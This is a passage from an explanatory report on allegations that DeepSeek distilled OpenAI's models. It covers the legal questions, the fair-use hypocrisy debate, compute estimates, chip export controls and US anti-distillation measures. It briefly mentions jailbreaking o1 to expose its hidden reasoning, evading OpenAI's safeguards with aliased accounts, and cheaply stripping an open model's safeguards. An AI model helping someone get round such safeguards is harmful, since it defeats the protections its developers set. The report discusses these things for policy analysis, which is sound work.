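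The main precedent on the other side is *Compulife v. Newman*, about a bot that collected insurance quotes from a public website. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites the appeals court's view that taking more quotes than any person could collect by hand "may well be" improper. But Compulife's site gave quotes to people, while OpenAI sells automated access and charges by volume, so a large number of requests is not suspicious in itself.

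The hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model is a better candidate for a trade secret. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick the model into revealing it. If DeepSeek's employees got around OpenAI's safeguards, as OpenAI told Congress, they took something the company was plainly trying to protect. The law is unsettled on whether tricking a model counts as improper means. IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices* mentions one trade-secret suit over jailbreaking (prompting a model past its safeguards), but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

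The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer system without authorization or reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed into a system do not break this law merely by misusing what they find there. So breaching OpenAI's terms is not enough to violate the Act, and Henderson and Lemley think it a stretch to call clever prompting hacking.

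False identities could change that. LawAI thinks they could support a civil or criminal claim, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers violations likely when a campaign uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls. The House committee alleged the use of aliases and dozens of accounts. OpenAI would have to show that it had blocked DeepSeek's people and that they deliberately regained access.

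### The word "unlawful" and the missing lawsuit

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that a breach of contract is not automatically a crime, so the breaches of terms that the House committee described only weakly support its word "unlawful". The aliases and disguised payments support the word better, but only if they amounted to fraud or unauthorized access, which nobody has yet had to prove.

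The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that, according to a White House memo, existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws were insufficient against large-scale distillation, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill against the theft of AI models. Critics objected that the bill relied too much on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They wanted it to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

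Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Tokyo in early February 2025 that the company had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now", according to the South China Morning Post. OpenAI appears not to have sued since. Before the accusation, Henderson and Lemley had explained why AI companies might hold back. If a company persuaded a court to enforce its terms against a rival, it would strengthen similar claims against itself by websites it had scraped. If it lost, it would help establish that such terms are unenforceable. Distance is another obstacle, since prosecutors often cannot reach people in China, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

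### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI trained its models on books, articles and web pages, mostly without asking or paying the authors. It defends this as fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Yet it forbids rivals to train on its models' output. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* called this "incredibly ironic" and added that OpenAI had sometimes broken other people's terms of service to get its data. DeepSeek's staff at least paid OpenAI something for the answers, if the House committee is right that they bought accounts.

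A federal judge in New York has not yet decided whether OpenAI's fair-use defence holds. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. The case also names Microsoft and now includes other publishers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the parties were waiting for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, on claims covering 10.8 million works. Newsday's *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reported the administration's support for OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

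A victory for OpenAI over the *Times* would help DeepSeek on copyright. If a developer may train on a newspaper's copyrighted articles without permission, it is hard to see why it may not train on chatbot answers that nobody owns. But fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and OpenAI could still sue DeepSeek for breach of contract. It would not strictly contradict itself by claiming fair use against the *Times* while enforcing a contract against DeepSeek. Critics complain that OpenAI wants consent to matter only when others need it from OpenAI.

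### Are the two cases really different?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that anyone may read a public web page, whereas DeepSeek's staff, if the accusation is true, promised not to build a rival from OpenAI's outputs, then hid who they were and did it anyway. Just Security similarly says that distillation is often legitimate, but that the fraudulent accounts and evasion of defences made the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 adversarial.

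However, many public pages have terms too. YouTube's forbid scraping, and Henderson and Lemley cite a report that OpenAI trained on YouTube material. The law gives scrapers some protection. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court held that Meta's terms did not bind a company that had scraped Facebook and Instagram without logging in. But most American courts hold visitors to a site's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, so an AI company that knew of a website's ban and scraped it anyway is in a poor position to complain about broken terms in general. Some of the disputed material may also have come from behind a paywall. The *Times* has drawn on newly unsealed OpenAI records about access to its paywalled articles. The remaining difference is that DeepSeek's staff may have used aliases and disguised payments, and such deception is worse than ignoring a notice on a website.

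The other defence is that copying a rival's product is different from learning from millions of texts. A single article contributes almost nothing to a large model, but a distiller can closely imitate one teacher model and sell a substitute for it. This argument is persuasive when most of the student model's ability comes from the teacher, but less so for R1 if, as DeepSeek says, R1 got most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning.

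OpenAI's products may also be substitutes for the work they were trained on. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Publishers would say that OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of the same kind of harm, though OpenAI's products affect more victims.

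### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI discussed fair use and DeepSeek in a submission to the White House science office on 13 March 2025, six weeks after it accused DeepSeek. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, asked the government to protect American companies' "freedom to learn" from copyrighted material. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's models "learn from the works and extract patterns" and make something new without eroding the commercial value of the originals.

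Lehane used DeepSeek to make this request seem urgent. He argued that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was narrowing, and that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data" whatever American courts decided. If American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The submission never mentions distillation. Lehane accused the Chinese Communist Party of regarding violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", but his examples of what China might steal include model weights and chip designs, not model outputs.

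Lehane's defence of training applies nearly as well to distillation. A student model also learns from texts and extracts patterns, usually without republishing them. Distillation is more likely to fail the commercial test, because R1 competed directly with o1, but ChatGPT may fail it too if Turley was right.

A reader of the submission could fairly conclude that OpenAI wants a freedom it denies its competitors. That would be a good reason to discount its moral complaint, and it might make a judge less sympathetic to OpenAI, but it would not make the accusation false. Whether DeepSeek's staff collected OpenAI's outputs in 2024 and trained R1 on them depends on account records and training data, and how OpenAI gathered its own data doesn't change that evidence.

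### Industry practice and R1's licence

Training on another company's outputs was common long before R1. In 2023 Stanford researchers built a small chatbot, Alpaca, by training Meta's Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model, and another group openly named its version GPT4All. Henderson and Lemley cite a news report that a prominent researcher had left Google because it trained on OpenAI-generated data, though Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all had terms against the practice, but by the end of 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had gone to court over such terms. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek could reasonably say that OpenAI had tolerated the practice, though a research project is a much smaller threat than a commercial rival.

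DeepSeek expressly allowed developers to distill R1 into other models. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. DeepSeek thus permits others to do what OpenAI accuses it of doing, but that does not give it permission to distill OpenAI's models.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, and saw this as evidence that the borrowing goes both ways. It shows that American companies benefit from Chinese work. But developers who follow an open model's licence have its maker's permission, while OpenAI complains that DeepSeek acted without its permission.

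## What does the accusation imply for chip export controls and the US–China race?

Even if DeepSeek copied from OpenAI, it still had to do most of the computing that went into R1, so the accusation only slightly changes the case for chip export controls. It matters more for how long American companies can stay ahead of competitors who can query their models. The US government has based its decisions about chip sales largely on other grounds, and most of its measures against distillation respond to later conduct.

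### Why R1 looked like a failure of export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to stop Chinese companies from training models as good as the best American ones. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips to comply with the first rules. The US government restricted the H800 too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had been able to buy it for months by then. When R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, many people concluded that the controls had failed.

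DeepSeek's reported costs made that conclusion tempting. Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million. *DeepSeek-R1* reports another 147,000 hours for R1, or $294,000. DeepSeek published the R1 figure only in September 2025, so the investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January were reacting to the V3 figure. Unlike Washington, they worried that if good models needed few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer everywhere, not just in China.

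Both figures estimate what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training runs. They leave out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips, and DeepSeek's report on V3 also excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. They therefore aren't comparable to an American company's whole budget, whether or not DeepSeek copied anyone. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, by the law firm Mintz, quotes the House committee's statement that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted from export" to China. That wording would also cover chips DeepSeek bought before the restrictions, so it does not prove smuggling.

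In a later joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) gave another reason to distrust the $5.6 million figure. They called it misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation, but they did not estimate that cost.

### How much copying could have saved

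The 800,000 or so examples in R1's large fine-tuning set were the most obvious place for copied answers. They averaged about 5,355 tokens each, while DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

800,000 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 billion tokens

4.3 billion / 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.03 per cent

Training on a token takes roughly the same amount of computing in pretraining as in fine-tuning. DeepSeek would have had to go through its fine-tuning set more than 30 times to use one per cent of the computing that went into pretraining V3-Base. So even if it had copied every fine-tuning example, it would still have needed the chips that trained V3-Base.

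Reinforcement learning uses more computing because the model has to write many long answers, and copied reasoning might have shortened this training. But DeepSeek's reported computing hours for R1, including reinforcement learning, are only about 5 per cent of the combined total for V3 and R1. Copying could not have reduced the reported total by much more than that.

Any important savings from distillation would have been in work DeepSeek did not report. A developer who can study a working model's answers may need fewer failed experiments and less data of its own. Mahmood noted that research and experiments take up most of the computing at many leading developers. A shortcut in research would therefore save chips as well as salaries, possibly far more than one would estimate from the final training runs alone. DeepSeek has not published its total research spending, so outsiders cannot tell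 whether it took such a shortcut or what it gained.

### Do the controls still bind?

Mahmood argued that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors force its companies to compete by illegitimate means. On this view, distillation is a sign that the controls work. Anthropic made a similar argument with its February 2026 disclosure, adding that extracting capabilities on a large scale itself requires advanced chips. But if R1 was cheap because DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's work, the savings must have been mostly in research, because the final training runs left little room for them.

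The opposite worry is that access to American models can partly replace chips. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told the reporters that the attraction was reusing the answer to one expensive query, since a Chinese team can keep it and train its own model on it. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

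That project had no stated connection to DeepSeek, but it shows that researchers in China could collect o1's visible answers, and thought them worth training on, two months before R1 came out. It also shows the method's limits, because Alibaba had already spent the computing needed to build a 72-billion-parameter model and the o1 answers only refined it. If distillation is valuable, that gives Washington a reason to restrict access to models as well as chips, but not a reason to drop its chip controls.

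People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026, even John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency (Moolenaar, 2026). He quoted Nvidia records that credited "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and noted V3's 2.788 million H800 hours. If that account is right, distillation is not needed to explain why V3's final training run was so cheap. Moolenaar did not say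 how much of the gain came from Nvidia's help and how much from DeepSeek's own work.

Chip controls can still be useful even if DeepSeek's efficiency is real, because an efficient company can train an even better model with more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a January 2025 essay. He took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value, said V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and concluded that the controls mattered more than before. His argument doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason to treat his view with caution.

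In November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were beginning to lose access to both models and chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that month. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay, and said new chip rules could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

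These accounts are anonymous, and staff at a company behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington. If the accounts are accurate, both kinds of access matter, and neither fully replaces the other. They describe Z.AI and Moonshot in 2026, when large-scale distillation was more established, so they provide little evidence of how much DeepSeek depended on distillation in 2024.

### Does distillation keep China a few months behind?

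Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood argued that independent innovation was very unlikely to produce such a consistent lag, but that distillation naturally would. A company that relies on copying has to wait for each new American release.

However, the lag was not especially consistent, with Epoch's estimates ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimates also cover 2023 and most of 2024, whereas the NSA, CISA and FBI date the Chinese campaigns only from "at least late 2024". Even a steady lag could have causes other than copying, such as the time it takes to read American research or a shortage of chips.

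R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, at the short end of Epoch's range. Copying could explain that speed, but so could OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning made o1 better at reasoning, which gave every competitor a reason to try the approach.

Distillation also doesn't guarantee that the follower stays behind. A company can use copied answers as a starting point and then improve its model through reinforcement learning, which brought large gains in R1-Zero. A student model that only imitates, however, will usually fall short of its teacher. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made much the same point in April 2026, when he wrote that foreign actors who extract capabilities cannot reproduce the full abilities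 of the American models.

More recent evidence suggests a shorter lag in at least one field. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their example was Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

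Five months is not much shorter than Epoch's average, and it measures the lag in only one field, whereas Epoch's index is general. Still, the example shows why even a steady lag may give little security. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimated that a user could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

### Chip sales since January 2025

When Sacks accused DeepSeek of distillation on 28 January 2025, he predicted that American AI companies would try to prevent distillation, and that this would slow down "copycat models". This remedy did not depend on selling China fewer chips.

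Mintz reported that in early April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked unlicensed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, mainly the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. The government told Nvidia it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, so this measure was not based on the distillation accusation.

The House committee published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April, too late to have prompted the H20 rule. The report recommended expanding the controls, giving the Commerce Department's export-control bureau more money and rewarding people who report violations. The committee cited both the alleged distillation and DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, but its advice on enforcement would make sense even if DeepSeek had never queried an OpenAI model.

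The administration reversed the H20 decision in July 2025. Sacks defended the reversal by arguing that keeping Nvidia out would give the Chinese market to Huawei. He evidently did not see the distillation he had alleged six months earlier as a reason to withhold the H20. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The resulting rule of January 2026 required exporters to certify that H200s would not be used for military purposes. In his letter that month, Moolenaar urged the Commerce Department to enforce this requirement strictly, even if that stopped all H200 sales to China. He mentioned theft from American AI companies, but his main argument was that the Chinese military had begun using DeepSeek's models although Nvidia had treated the company as an ordinary civilian customer. That concern would remain even if DeepSeek had trained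 R1 entirely on its own.

The United States tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that were already providing more than that amount have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

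The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H800 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1's reinforcement learning, which is below the threshold, but 2,048 to train V3, which is well above it. A rule of this kind would therefore have affected V3's training, which copied answers could not replace.

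According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The announcement did not mention distillation.

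### Measures against distillation

In a memo on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He argued, according to the security professionals' association ASIS, that distilled models can appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. But the memo is not binding and, as The Next Web noted, included no sanctions. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that year, so it would have had a basis even if nobody had accused DeepSeek over R1.

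Congress considered stronger action. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the entities responsible, and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms generally need a licence to supply. The bill would also allow, but not require, the President to freeze their assets.

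The required assessment may be the most useful part of the bill. Just Security observed that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any particular Chinese developer, and the government would have to investigate that question. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass both chambers, and it appears not to have become law.

The US government nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List for a reason other than distillation. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listing but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, wrote that the reason was DeepSeek's help to the Chinese military and intelligence services. In mid-October, Zhou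 (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote that Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Zhipu was on the list for other reasons and still produced the model that worried the two House committees, so a listing might not have held DeepSeek back much.

The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 is the official measure that depends most directly on the claim about R1. The House committee had called distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely", but the agencies stated it as fact. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. Their statement deserves some weight because they may have had intelligence that OpenAI lacked, but they published no account records or samples of the data.

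The agencies' details also fit the original R1 poorly. They listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time to train the original R1, but omits o1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they did not say so.

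The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts and traffic, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This advice does not depend on when DeepSeek started. It responds mainly to the methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had described in 2026.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, they defended the technique and said they were open to acting against conduct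 that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.
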